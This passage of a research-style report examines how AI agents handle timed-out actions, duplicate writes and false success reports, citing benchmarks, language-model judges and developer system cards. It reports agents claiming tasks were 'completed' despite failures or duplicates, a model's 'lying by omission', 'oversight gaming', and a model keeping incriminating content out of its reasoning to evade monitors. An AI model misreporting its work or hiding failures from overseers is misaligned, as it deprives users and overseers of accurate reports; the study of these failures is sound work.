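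A refusal can also mislead when an earlier reply was lost. Suppose a ground station sends a long-running command and doesn't receive the drone's first reply. The station repeats the command, as the rules require. The drone is already carrying out the first copy, so it answers `MAV_RESULT_TEMPORARILY_REJECTED`. An agent that considers only this answer will report that the drone refused the order. Later progress messages would reveal the mistake if they got through, but the agent may already have written its report.

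Silence after a request to cancel is similarly ambiguous. The request or the reply may have been lost, or the drone may have already finished, in which case it should ignore the request.

When updates on a long-running command stop coming, the ground station should end the exchange and "notify the user if appropriate". The protocol lets the programmer decide when a notice is appropriate. If the programmer leaves it out, the station returns to idle just as it would after a success, so an agent that checks whether the station is idle can mistake an abandoned command for a finished one.

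### The operator and the agent

When a radio operator and an AI agent each send an order to Unit 11 and hear nothing back, they know equally little about whether it arrived, and neither can find out by reasoning alone. They differ in how they record that uncertainty and in what else they know about the link.

When a message is not acknowledged, an operator logs its time and leaves the acknowledgment space blank, which the next operator on duty will see and understand without explanation. An agent has to end its work with a written message, which can easily leave out a missing acknowledgment. "All units informed" is shorter and more fluent than a list of the units that did not reply. The following table compares an entry that the evidence supports with a sentence that overstates what is known.

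| What the headquarters has | Supported entry | Unsupported sentence |
|---|---|---|
| No answer from Unit 11 | "Sent 0540, not acknowledged" | "Unit 11 did not receive the order" |
| No answer from a ship under radio silence | "Sent three times, reply not expected before 1800" | "The ship has its orders" |
| "Accepted" from a relay | "With the relay since 0541" | "Unit 12 informed" |
| `STATUS_MACHINE_RECEIPT` from a drone | "The drone's software has the task" | "The drone is on its way" |
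| `MAV_RESULT_ACCEPTED` from a drone, with no earlier progress message | "Command accepted, completion not confirmed" | "The drone has reached the point" |

The second row depends on information from outside the reply. The operator can tell an expected silence from a worrying one because someone has briefed the watch that the ship is under radio silence. The agent knows this only if its instructions include it or a tool supplies it. Otherwise, the agent can't tell the first two rows apart.

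People can handle this badly too. In the *Liberty* case, trained officers received an urgent order by telephone and waited more than three hours before passing it on, and clerks at an office in Maryland filed a message meant for a ship in the Mediterranean. An empty space in a log helps only if someone with the authority to act reads it. The case shows that one level of command can truthfully acknowledge a message while the next level fails completely. It isn't an example of a false success report, because the subcommittee's account quotes no headquarters as claiming that the ship had moved.

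The parallel is also weaker because the faults in the tests by Li and by Kaynar and colleagues came from software, and an agent could usually query the system again within moments. On a jammed link, the jamming that blocks an order may also block the agent's attempt to check whether it arrived. Researchers would need new measurements before applying the rates of false reports in those tests to military links.

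The most important difference is probably that an operator stays on watch after sending a message, while an agent stops running once it reports. The operator can log an acknowledgment that arrives at 1800 beside the order sent at 0540. If the agent reports at 0541, it will not be running when the acknowledgment arrives, and the report will go uncorrected unless the designer has assigned another program or a person to correct it. An agent that must finish within minutes, on a link where answers take hours, has to report while the outcome is still unknown.

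## What agents do after a timed-out action

When the order to Unit 11 times out, the agent has to decide what to do before it writes its report. The right choice depends on what happened to the first request, which the agent can't tell from the timeout.

| Choice | Works if | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Send again at once | The first request never arrived, or the receiver discards repeats | A duplicate |
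| Check, and send again if nothing is there | The check is up to date and no request is still on its way | A duplicate, if the first request is late or not yet visible |
| Wait, then check | The longest possible delay is short and known | Lost time, and a duplicate if the delay outlasts the wait |
| Report the outcome as unknown | Someone reads the report and can find out | An omission, if the request never arrived and nobody follows up |

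An agent can also carry on as if the order had arrived, which leads to a false success report whenever it didn't.

Calls that got no answer in time made up about 10% of the tool failures counted in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a language model to sort problem reports from 1,774 open-source MCP projects. Of 14,829 failures, 1,217 were calls that never got an answer and 233 were late answers. The real share may be higher, because people tend to report faults they can reproduce, and a brief network failure is hard to reproduce.

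Retrying immediately does the most harm when the first request succeeded and only the reply was lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) created this situation in 12 workflows, such as wire transfers and subscription renewals, with two small Llama models. The harness repeated every failed call up to three times, and 53.3% of 960 trials ended with a duplicate. Attaching idempotency keys to every call lowered the rate only to 45.4%, because just three of the 12 services supported them; those three produced no duplicates.

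### Li's test of nine models

Li asked whether the model, the harness or the tool determines how often agents duplicate an action. The test environment, LIMBO, simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Its 12 task templates range from announcing a release on two platforms to rolling out a repair with about ten separate writes. LIMBO attaches a fault to one chosen write and records every effect in a ledger. A program, rather than a judge model, compares the ledger with the task.

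Four of the 12 fault types cause most of the trouble:

- **Lost reply.** The service carries out the request, but the agent sees a timeout.
- **Misleading error.** The service carries out the request, but the agent sees a server error.
- **Late commit.** The agent sees a timeout, and the request takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it.
- **Redelivery.** The agent sees a success, but the network has delivered the request twice.

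For comparison, some runs return the same timeout or server error when the request never took effect. The agents couldn't tell these runs from the ones where it had. In 87% of matched pairs, their first action after a timeout was the same whether or not the service had done the work. The first action was the same about as often in two runs of the same case (82%).

The next table gives the share of runs with a duplicate. The last column gives the share of all faulted runs in which every required action took effect exactly once.

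| Model | Lost reply, misleading error or partial batch | Late commit | Redelivery | Exactly once, all faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% | 69% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% | 71% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% | 63% |
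| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% | 51% |

GPT-4.1 completed only 87% of its runs, so Li excludes it from the pooled figures. The intervals for late commits extend about 15 points either way, too wide to rank most of the models, although Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 is clear.

When the reply was lost, the first six models in the table, which Li counts as frontier models, duplicated the write in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked before sending again. Their rate was 8% after a misleading error and 56% when the write committed late. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini together duplicated the write in 18% of runs after a lost reply and 47% after a misleading error.

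Agents in this environment erred mostly by repeating an action and rarely by omitting one. When the request had never taken effect, they completed the task in 99% of runs and created a duplicate in 0.6%.

These figures may make the agents look better than they are, because every instruction ended with a request to perform each action exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults where a check can show whether the action went through. The rate rose from 29% to 51% for the weaker models and from 4% to 7% for the frontier models.

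### The duplicate LinkedIn post

The duplicate LinkedIn post mentioned earlier came from a late commit. Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on Weibo and LinkedIn, open a ticket and send an email. The table tracks the LinkedIn post.

| Agent's action | What the agent could see | True state |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the announcement | Timeout | The request is still on its way |
| Lists recent posts | No announcement | The request is still on its way |
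| Posts again | Success | One post, with the first request still on its way |
| Lists recent posts again | One announcement | The same |
| Opens the ticket, sends the email, reports "completed" | Successes | The same |
| None, since the run has ended | Nothing | The first request takes effect, and there are two posts |

The agent checked LIMBO's list of LinkedIn posts before and after it posted again. The list is always up to date, but it shows only the posts that are there now, and the agent needed to know whether another was still coming.

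More checks would not have solved the problem. Li proves this for any agent that relies on checks alone, when the service can't recognise a repeat. With numbers filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose an agent always gets the work done within ten minutes of a timeout, even if the first request has vanished. To do that, it must send the request again within those ten minutes.
2. Now suppose the first request hasn't vanished but will take effect after 13 minutes. Until then, every check gives the same result as before.
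3. The agent therefore behaves as before and sends the request again within ten minutes.
4. The first request takes effect at minute 13, and the work is done twice.

Without help from the service, an agent can rule out duplicates only by knowing the longest possible delay or by accepting that a lost request may never be carried out. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues say their check-first wrapper leaves a small window for duplicates, but if commits can happen late, that window is as long as the longest delay.

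All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a request created a duplicate. Nearly all were using services whose lists are slow to show new actions, and they measured the delay from the timeout instead of from when the action took effect. Suppose an email request times out after 30 seconds, but the email is sent after 90. LIMBO's sent-mail folder can lag by two minutes, so the email may not appear until 210 seconds after the request. An agent that waits two minutes from the timeout checks the folder at 150 seconds, finds nothing and sends the email again.

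Li then moved the waiting into the harness, which held back each repeat for a set time. When every late request took 90 seconds, a wait of two minutes plus the lag gave the right result in 99% of runs. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even an hour's wait gave the right result in only 84%, and the average run took 50 minutes. When every service accepted idempotency keys, 92% of runs gave the right result, and runs took about a minute.

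Given the same LinkedIn task and fault, GPT-6 Astra asked the on-call operator instead of posting again, and the announcement appeared once. LIMBO's operator always knows what happened and answers after 15 simulated minutes, which few real operators could match. By then, a request with a 90-second delay has gone through.

Agents asked the operator most often when they had no way to check whether an action had taken effect. In LIMBO, agents can't list posts on the platform X, and frontier models asked the operator in 87% of the runs where a timed-out post had taken effect or would do so later. They duplicated 13% of these posts, compared with 28 to 31% of the repeatable writes they could look up. A check that can't show late requests was therefore worse than no check, at least when a reliable operator was available.

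In the earlier example of a key making a repeated call safe, Opus 5.5 was posting to Mastodon. Its second call carried the key `lumen-7.11.2-announce-mastodon`, and only one post appeared. Li's printed trace cuts off the first call before any key, but that call must have carried the same key for the service to recognise the repeat.

The two runs don't isolate the effect of keys. The Mastodon request had already taken effect and only its reply was missing, so checking the list would also have prevented the duplicate. Better evidence comes from 432 late commits in which agents resent the request with its original key, none of which produced a duplicate. In 56 other cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate.

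### The model's share and the tool's share

A tool's contract is what it guarantees its callers, such as whether it accepts keys and how far its lists lag. Li estimated how much of the explainable variation in duplicates came from the model, the contract and the type of fault.

| Faults | Model | Contract | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check can settle the outcome (lost reply, misleading error, partial batch) | 53% | 30% | 18% |
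| A check cannot settle it (late commit, redelivery) | 8% | 81% | 10% |

Li added this split after the planned analysis, which pooled all the faults and put the model's share at 9% and the contract's at 36%. The shares also depend on which models and tools Li tested. With only frontier models, the model's share in the first row would have been smaller, because those models differ little from one another.

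Li avoided this problem with a direct experiment that gave every write that was unsafe to repeat an optional key, described the key in the tool's documentation, and changed nothing else. Four models attached keys in 98% of faulted runs without being told to. Their duplicate rate fell from 61% to 9% after late commits and from 74% to 7% after redelivery. Under the original contracts, no model in the study had a duplicate rate nearly as low as 9% after late commits.

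Duplicate rates varied little by harness, at 27% in GitHub Copilot CLI, 29% in Hermes, 30% in Codex CLI and 26% in Li's minimal harness. But a harness can make results worse if it repeats failed calls before the model sees the error, as many programming libraries do by default. With that setting, the share of runs that completed every action exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

A more careful layer can also lead to more duplicates. Li's guard attaches keys where a service accepts them and checks before any repeat. With it, the share of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash runs that completed the action exactly once rose from 59% to 76%. But the guard also includes a notice to the model that it will check before repeating a write. With the guard in place, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator for help after only 3% of late commits, down from 12%, and its rate of duplicates after late commits rose from 50% to 71%.

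### Duplicates reported as clean success

In the main experiment, 1,279 runs produced at least one duplicate. The agent reported "completed" in 90% of them (95% interval 78 to 96%). In 80% it also listed no uncertain operations, although the report form has a field for them.

Some agents had more reason for doubt than others. Li's figures for eight of the models imply that about 85% of the duplicates came from late commits and redeliveries. After a redelivery, the agent had received an ordinary success, so nothing in its history contradicted "completed". After a late commit, its history showed that one request had timed out and that it had sent another. The agent could have written: "The first LinkedIn request timed out and may still go through. Please check later for a second post."

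The agents also showed no sign of taking extra care when a mistake would be permanent. In 9.6% of runs, they repeated irreversible writes, such as emails, after an unclear fault without checking first. For reversible writes the figure was 6.3%, and the difference could be due to chance.

An agent may not report a problem even when its check reveals one. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) tested agents on tasks with a deadline for reaching a target state. Of 56 runs without injected faults, 23 missed this requirement, and agents reported success in 21 of those 23. In 20 of these 21 runs, the agent had read back the state at least once. Some agents had seen a target state that contradicted their report, and others had seen only that a job had been submitted.

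### When a late request undoes newer work

A delayed request can also override a newer order. Suppose the order "take the northern road" times out, the agent sends it again and Unit 11 acknowledges. An hour later headquarters changes the route, the agent sends "take the southern road" and Unit 11 acknowledges that too. Then the first copy of the northern order, held up at a relay, arrives. The unit takes the northern road, but the last entry in the agent's history is an acknowledged order to take the southern one.

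A key or a version number on each order would let the unit recognise an old copy. Wording each order so that it is safe to repeat would not help here, because repeating "take the northern road" is harmless only until the unit receives a different order.

Li (2026), in *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools*, reproduced such conflicts by delaying requests to real software. In one file test, the original write stalled after opening the file. A retry then wrote the correct text and reported success. When the original write resumed, it emptied the file and then wrote the text again. A program that read the file between those two steps would have found it empty, even though a check at the end would have found the right contents.

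Li also compared three rules for cases where the original reply never came. Resending blindly completed nine workflows, three of them with a wrong result. Waiting for the original reply completed none. Resending only when a formal model showed it was safe completed six, all correctly.

Something similar can happen on an agent's own machine. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists a corner case that harness builders should test for, in which a command keeps running after the reply that started it has dropped out. The model never receives the command's identifier, so it has no easy way to check what happened to the command.

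### RetryBench: one choice in three hidden states

LIMBO scores each run by its actual outcome, so an agent that resends a request without evidence that it failed gets full credit if the request happened to be lost. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) scores the agent's choice instead. Its four tasks come from software work, such as starting an automated build or publishing a release. In each, a call has timed out and a check has returned "not found". That result could mean that the call failed for good, that it is still pending, or that it succeeded but the check is out of date.

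The agent makes one choice, and a simulator replays it in all three states. The table shows how many times the action has taken effect once nothing is still pending.

| Choice | Failed | Pending | Done but hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send again with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Send again without a valid key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait, or report the outcome as unresolved | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Report completion and stop | 0 | 1 | 1 |

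Liu and colleagues count repeating a call as justified only if a valid key makes the repeat harmless, or if the evidence rules out both that the first call has taken effect and that it still could. A "not found" result doesn't rule out both, so repeating the call without a valid key is unjustified even when it happens to work.

The first study gave three GPT-5.6 models a full description of the contract and the original key. Some prompts also showed a second, invalid key, as a log might show another operation's key. Sol and Terra used the original key in all 40 decisions under every wording. Luna's choices depended on how the prompt described the extra key.

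| Description of the extra key | Original key used | Unjustified repeat | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

Three further wordings of each type gave a similar pattern. Luna used the original key in 27 of 120 decisions when the extra key was called a recovery key, and in 113 of 120 when it had a neutral name. Every unjustified repeat in the study used the invalid key. The researchers chose the wordings, so the figures don't show how often such confusion would occur in practice.

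The last two rows of the table show why counting duplicates is not enough. Neither wording led to any duplicates, but Luna finished the work safely 39 times out of 40 with the neutral name and only 22 times with the "unrelated" label. An agent that always answered "unresolved" would also create no duplicates, but it would never finish a recovery, even when a safe key was available, and in one state out of three the work would stay undone.

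Counting correct endings has the opposite flaw, because it would reward an agent that did nothing and always reported completion. Forty decisions in three states give 120 outcomes. That agent would get 80 of them right, because the action takes effect anyway in two of the three states. Under "Candidate recovery key", Luna got 41 right. Its ten safe repeats ended correctly in all three states, and its 11 unjustified repeats in only one. No model chose to do nothing and report completion in any of the 1,728 decisions across both studies.

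Both calculations weight the three states equally, which is a scoring convention. On a real link, each state's probability depends on where messages get lost.

In the second study, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 had no key, and the prompt did not explain how far they could trust the check. Liu and colleagues varied only the order of the four options and whether a line labelled the evidence as weak. The table gives the share of decisions in which the model resent the request.

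| Model and prompt | "Retry" listed first | "Retry" listed later |
|---|---|---|
| Terra, evidence labelled weak | 38 of 48 (79%) | 139 of 144 (97%) |
| Terra, no label | 39 of 48 (81%) | 142 of 144 (99%) |
| GPT-5.4, evidence labelled weak | 27 of 48 (56%) | 112 of 144 (78%) |
| GPT-5.4, no label | 28 of 48 (58%) | 123 of 144 (85%) |

Putting "retry" first made both models choose it less often, by 17 to 27 percentage points. Most of the difference came from two of the four tasks, and the researchers have no firm explanation for it. Both models usually sent the request again with nothing to prevent a duplicate, although the prompt included no warning that the first call might still be pending.

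A single decision can also mislead about how a model behaves in a longer run. In a side test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol chose "unresolved" in all 128 decisions. In LIMBO, the same model duplicated the write after 65% of late commits. The tasks and settings differed, and RetryBench switched off the models' written reasoning. But choosing "unresolved" ends a RetryBench trial, whereas an agent in LIMBO can make up to 40 tool calls, any of which can send the request again.

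## Why the final report says done

After its last check or retry, an agent may tell the user that a failed task is done. This usually happens because the agent had no evidence of the failure, had evidence but left it out, or had to use a report form with no option for "failed".

| Cause | What the agent's history contains | Example with the twelve units |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not know | Nothing that contradicts "done" | The directory listed only ten units, and all ten acknowledged |
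| The agent left the failure out | An error, a refusal or a missing reply | The call to Unit 10 returned an error, and the agent wrote "All units informed" |
| The form had no place for it | Possibly a clear failure | The harness records "success" whenever the agent finishes |

The user reads the same word in all three cases, so only the history can show which cause was at work.

### Failures the agent missed and failures it left out

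Hidden errors and silent ingestion keep an agent from learning of a failure. An agent can also carry out an action correctly but be wrong about what the action achieved. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents misbehave. One researcher emailed a secret to Ash, an agent running on Kimi K2.5, and then asked it to delete the message.

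Ash had no tool for deleting email. It reset its own mail setup with the researcher's approval, reported "Email account RESET completed" and claimed the secret was gone. Ash's owner opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there.

Ash had lost access to its mail, so its report of the reset was accurate. Its claim about the secret was false because the reset removed only the local setup. Ash probably didn't know this, and after the reset it could no longer open the mailbox to check. Shapira and colleagues write that in several cases agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted the report.

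Other tests show models ignoring information they did receive. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni gave 19 models 750 tasks in which a simulated tool returned a fact that contradicted what a model would probably expect, such as an unusual share price. The median model ignored the result 12.24% of the time in finance tasks, compared with 0.68% in cybersecurity. (These medians leave out two models that called tools almost indiscriminately.) The tools had not failed, so the test doesn't measure false success reports. But if a model can report the share price it expected instead of the one it received, it can presumably misreport the outcome of a refund in the same way.

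Kaynar and colleagues tried instructing agents not to fabricate. The table shows how this affected the share of runs that ended in fabrication, which gives indirect evidence of how often agents notice a failure and leave it out of the final report.

| Fault | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 15% | 6% |
| Login required | 13% | 7% |
| Network error | 14% | 10% |
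| Partial success | 38% | 40% |

The instruction contained no information about the fault, so where it reduced fabrication, some agents must already have had enough evidence to report honestly and needed only a reason to do so. It made no difference in cases of partial success, which is consistent with agents not having noticed that anything was wrong.

### False success without broken tools

Kaynar and colleagues broke their tools on purpose, while Advani counted false successes in runs without injected faults. Advani took the runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. A program then compares the final state with the one the task required. Of 9,876 runs by eight models, 1,730 failed.

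| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of the failed runs. (Advani also gives the retail figure as 48%.) Most runs succeeded, so the 616 false successes make up about 6% of all runs, and about 10% of runs in airline and retail.

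In telecom, the simulated customer can also operate the system and look at its state. A customer who can see that the phone still doesn't work will presumably say so before the agent closes the case. This may explain the low share of false successes, but the 3% is based on one domain and 15 cases, and telecom tasks differ from the rest in other ways too. Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

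Advani sorted the failures by searching each closing message for set phrases. "Successfully" or "has been" counted as a claim of completion, while "I cannot" or "shall I proceed" counted as a sign of an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as unclear. A manual check of 200 failed runs agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of cases.

The phrases can't show what the agent got wrong. Suppose a customer asks for an exchange, but the agent cancels the order and writes "your order has been cancelled". The phrase search would count this as a false success because the task failed, even though the agent reported its action accurately. Its mistake was misjudging what the customer wanted.

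Agents may commonly fail tasks even when their claims match their tool calls. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three models on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and used GPT-5 to judge whether the agents' claims matched their calls. The claims matched in 79 to 99% of runs, depending on the model and the domain. As an airline agent, GPT-5 failed 40% of its tasks, and its claims didn't match its calls in 7% of its runs. Even if all those mismatches occurred in failed runs, they would account for less than a fifth of its failures. The same calculation for Mistral-Large-3, the weakest of the three, gives at most 35%.

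Both figures are below the 45% that Advani found for airline runs. The comparison is rough, because the models were different and the judge may have missed some disagreements, but it suggests that in many false successes the agent called a tool and was wrong about whether the call met the request.

Some agents claimed actions they never took. Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action after the customer had confirmed it and then didn't carry it out. The test occasionally prevented an action, because the simulated customer confirmed it and ended the conversation in the same message.

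In Advani's data, false successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. They made up 30 to 35% of failures for the two Claude models and 40 to 50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5. All eight models predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

These shares describe how a model fails, but they can't be used to rank models by how many false reports they produce. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated in fewer runs than Llama-3.1-8B. But Haiku also failed much less often, so fabrications made up 51% of its failures and 32% of Llama's. A model that improves by turning honest failures into successes will look worse on Advani's measure, even if it makes no more false claims than before.

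### A status field that always says "success"

AppWorld, the other benchmark in Advani's study, simulates personal apps for email, payments, music and shopping. Its agents finish by writing a status of "success" or "fail" to a database, rather than sending a closing message to a customer, and a program checks separately whether the task succeeded. Advani used published runs of four agent designs with GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all models from 2024 or earlier.

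| Design | Wrote "success" | Wrote "fail" | Wrote nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| `react` | 1,503 | 0 | 837 |
| `plan_exec` | 1,099 | 0 | 1,241 |
| `full_code_refl` | 1,224 | 293 | 823 |
| `ipfuncall` | 790 | 161 | 219 |

Agents built on `react` and `plan_exec` recorded "success" in all 2,602 runs where they wrote a status. The database accepted "fail" from the other two designs, so the uniform result came from how these two used the field. Their "success" means only that the agent reached the end of its work. A model that knew it had failed would have left the same record as one that believed it had succeeded, so these runs can't show whether the model was honest.

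Advani therefore measured false success only in `full_code_refl` and `ipfuncall`. Of their 1,879 failed runs with a status, 1,425 (75.8%) had the status "success". This result applies to old models and leaves out runs that stopped without a status. It is useful mainly because the label doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the agent's wording.

The share was highest on the easiest tasks, at 88.2%, and fell to 70.1% on the hardest. On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. False success typically involved long series of read requests, while honest failure typically involved repeated attempts to change something. An agent that mostly reads data and stops early has few chances to encounter an error. This fits the earlier finding by Kaynar and colleagues that the agents that most often repeated a visibly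 failing call fabricated least.

Even the designs that used both words had no way to record "partly done" or "unknown". A form with more options would not help every agent. Li's form had a field for uncertain operations, but agents left it empty in most of the runs that had produced a duplicate.

### Why language-model judges miss these reports

Companies that can't check every run by hand often have a second language model read the history and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani measured how well such judges pick out false successes using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If a judge gives each run a suspicion score, its AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success scores higher than a randomly chosen true success. A judge that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

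Five models judged runs under five sets of instructions. They read the whole run, read it without its closing message, read only the customer's requests and the tool data, used a checklist, or judged the run turn by turn. Three of the models also judged with the official task specification, which lists the expected actions. No combination of model and condition exceeded 0.65. The table shows three of the conditions.

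| Judge | Whole run | Without closing message | With task specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.529 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | Not tested |

Four of the five judges did better when they could not see the closing message. Advani concludes that judges take confident language as evidence of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1 for completion, three of the judges rated runs with completion phrases 0.27 to 0.36 points higher than runs that admitted failure, whatever the real outcome. Judging by the wording is usually reasonable, because an agent that writes "I cannot" has usually failed, but it gives the wrong answer when an agent confidently reports success and the work isn't done.

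In a more direct test, Advani had another model rewrite the closing messages of honest failures to claim success, without changing the tool calls. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases. Wording alone can therefore mislead a judge, but it didn't in about three quarters of the cases, so it can't be the whole explanation.

Advani also reports that judges scored at most 0.54 on AppWorld. This adds little, because all 200 AppWorld runs in that test had failed. The judges had to say whether the task was complete, so a perfect judge would have called every run a failure and scored 0.5.

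A simple text classifier did better on tau2-bench. It counts words and pairs of neighbouring words in a run, and a set of decision trees turns the counts into a score. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. Advani then compared it with the best judge, assuming people can review only the 10% of runs that look most suspicious. The first two rows below are Advani's, and the last two are calculated from them.

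| With 10% of runs flagged | Classifier | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| False successes caught | 72% | 13% |
| Flags that were correct | 50% | 58% |
| False successes in the test set | 7% | 45% |
| Most that any method could catch | 100% | 22% |

Comparing 72% with 13% is unfair to the judge because false successes were so common in its test set that flagging 10% of the runs could have caught at most 22% of them. The classifier still does better on AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common false successes are, scoring 0.83 to the judge's 0.64.

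The classifier doesn't check the database either. It learned from labelled examples how failed airline and retail conversations tend to read. When Advani trained it on one of these domains and tested it on the other, its AUROC fell to 0.67.

Judges can do well on other questions. Cao and colleagues gave a GPT-5 judge the company's policy and the correct solution, and asked it to find specific faults, such as an invented rule or a false price, in airline runs that the benchmark had scored as successes. Manual review confirmed 94 to 95% of the 131 runs it flagged. The judge therefore raised few false alarms, but this result doesn't show how many faults it missed. Missing false reports is the weakness Advani found.

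### Does written reasoning help?

When the agents in the tests by Kaynar and colleagues could not write out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs. Correct answers stayed at about 45.5%, while runs in which the agents admitted failure fell from 37.1% to about 29%, which accounts for nearly all of the increase in fabrication. Writing out their reasoning made these agents more likely to admit failure but didn't help them solve more tasks.

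In Advani's data, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which had special training in written reasoning, had the largest share of false successes. In its reasoning, the model explained why the requested action should have worked and then planned how to tell the customer, without checking the state of the system.

Both results can be true because Advani, like Kraishan, compared different models with one another. Advani did not test Qwen with its reasoning switched off, and Qwen's share of false successes might have been even higher without it.

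What the agent reasons about probably matters too. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, a tool had just returned faulty data, and a sentence such as "this result looks incomplete" could stop the agent from using it. Qwen's reasoning started from the assumption that the task was complete. With the twelve units, an agent that writes "I have nine acknowledgments and need twelve" has compared its evidence with the postcondition, while one that writes "the messages went out, so the units should have the route" has argued for "done" without looking at the replies.

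Advani also notes that Qwen's reasoning averaged 1,274 characters in false successes, compared with 486 for other models. This doesn't show that long reasoning is linked to false reports, because Qwen's reasoning may also be long when it succeeds.

### Mistaken and deliberate reports

Qwen's false reports look like mistakes, because it also treats the task as complete in its private reasoning. For a user's purposes, a false report is deliberate if the agent notes the failure in its reasoning but denies or omits it in the report. An error in the history doesn't show that the report was deliberate, because the agent may have overlooked or misread the error.

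Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 may have found a case of deliberate omission. According to *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a blog post about the document Anthropic published with the model, testers told the model it could use a search tool whose results the user would not see, then supplied fake results. The model showed some instances of "lying by omission" about Anthropic. The test concerned information about a company rather than the outcome of an action, but an agent reporting on its own tool calls also has information its user can't see.

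OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related behaviour. It uses "metagaming" for a model's written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, and "oversight gaming" for acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the evaluation was meant to measure. Writing "done" would count as oversight gaming if the agent knew the task had failed and reasoned that "the grader only reads my summary", but not if it believed the task was done.

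The distinction depends on reading the model's reasoning, and that method is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that Astra hides failures from ordinary users. But if a model's reasoning doesn't mention a failure, investigators now have less reason to conclude that the model missed it.

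### Training as a cause

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. What the model learns to report therefore depends on what the grader checks.

A grader that checks only the final state, as the program in tau2-bench does, gives a failed task zero whether the agent claims success or honestly reports the failure. Training on that score alone would not favor the honest report. A language-model grader that reads the transcript could be worse, because if it has the bias that Advani found in judges, it will sometimes score a failed task with a confident ending higher than the same failure honestly reported.

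A simple calculation shows what a grader would have to do to make honesty pay. Suppose it gives one point for a true "done", no points for "unknown" or "failed", and deducts *c* points for a false "done". If the agent's evidence gives the task a chance *p* of having succeeded, the average score for writing "done" is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

This is above zero, and so better than "unknown", whenever *p* is greater than *c* / (1 + *c*). With no deduction, "done" scores better on average even if success is very unlikely. With a deduction of one point, success must be more than 50% likely for "done" to score better, and with nine points, more than 90%. After the timeout for Unit 11 on a link that loses 10% of messages each way, the chance that the order arrived is 47%, so an agent trained without a deduction would score higher on average by claiming success.

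Advani and Kaynar and colleagues tested finished models, so their results can't show how much training contributed. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, both connect grading with behaviour. OpenAI says its alignment improvements for Astra range from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic mentions the model's tendency to reason about how its outputs will be graded. The effects on the model's behaviour appeared modest, but the company considers the trend worth watching.

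The laboratories have also measured behaviour close to false reporting, and newer models mostly do better. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, though these flags cover much more than false reports. Leaving flawed code unreported is closer to hiding a failure, and Anthropic states that Opus 4.8 is much less likely to do this than any of the company's previous models.

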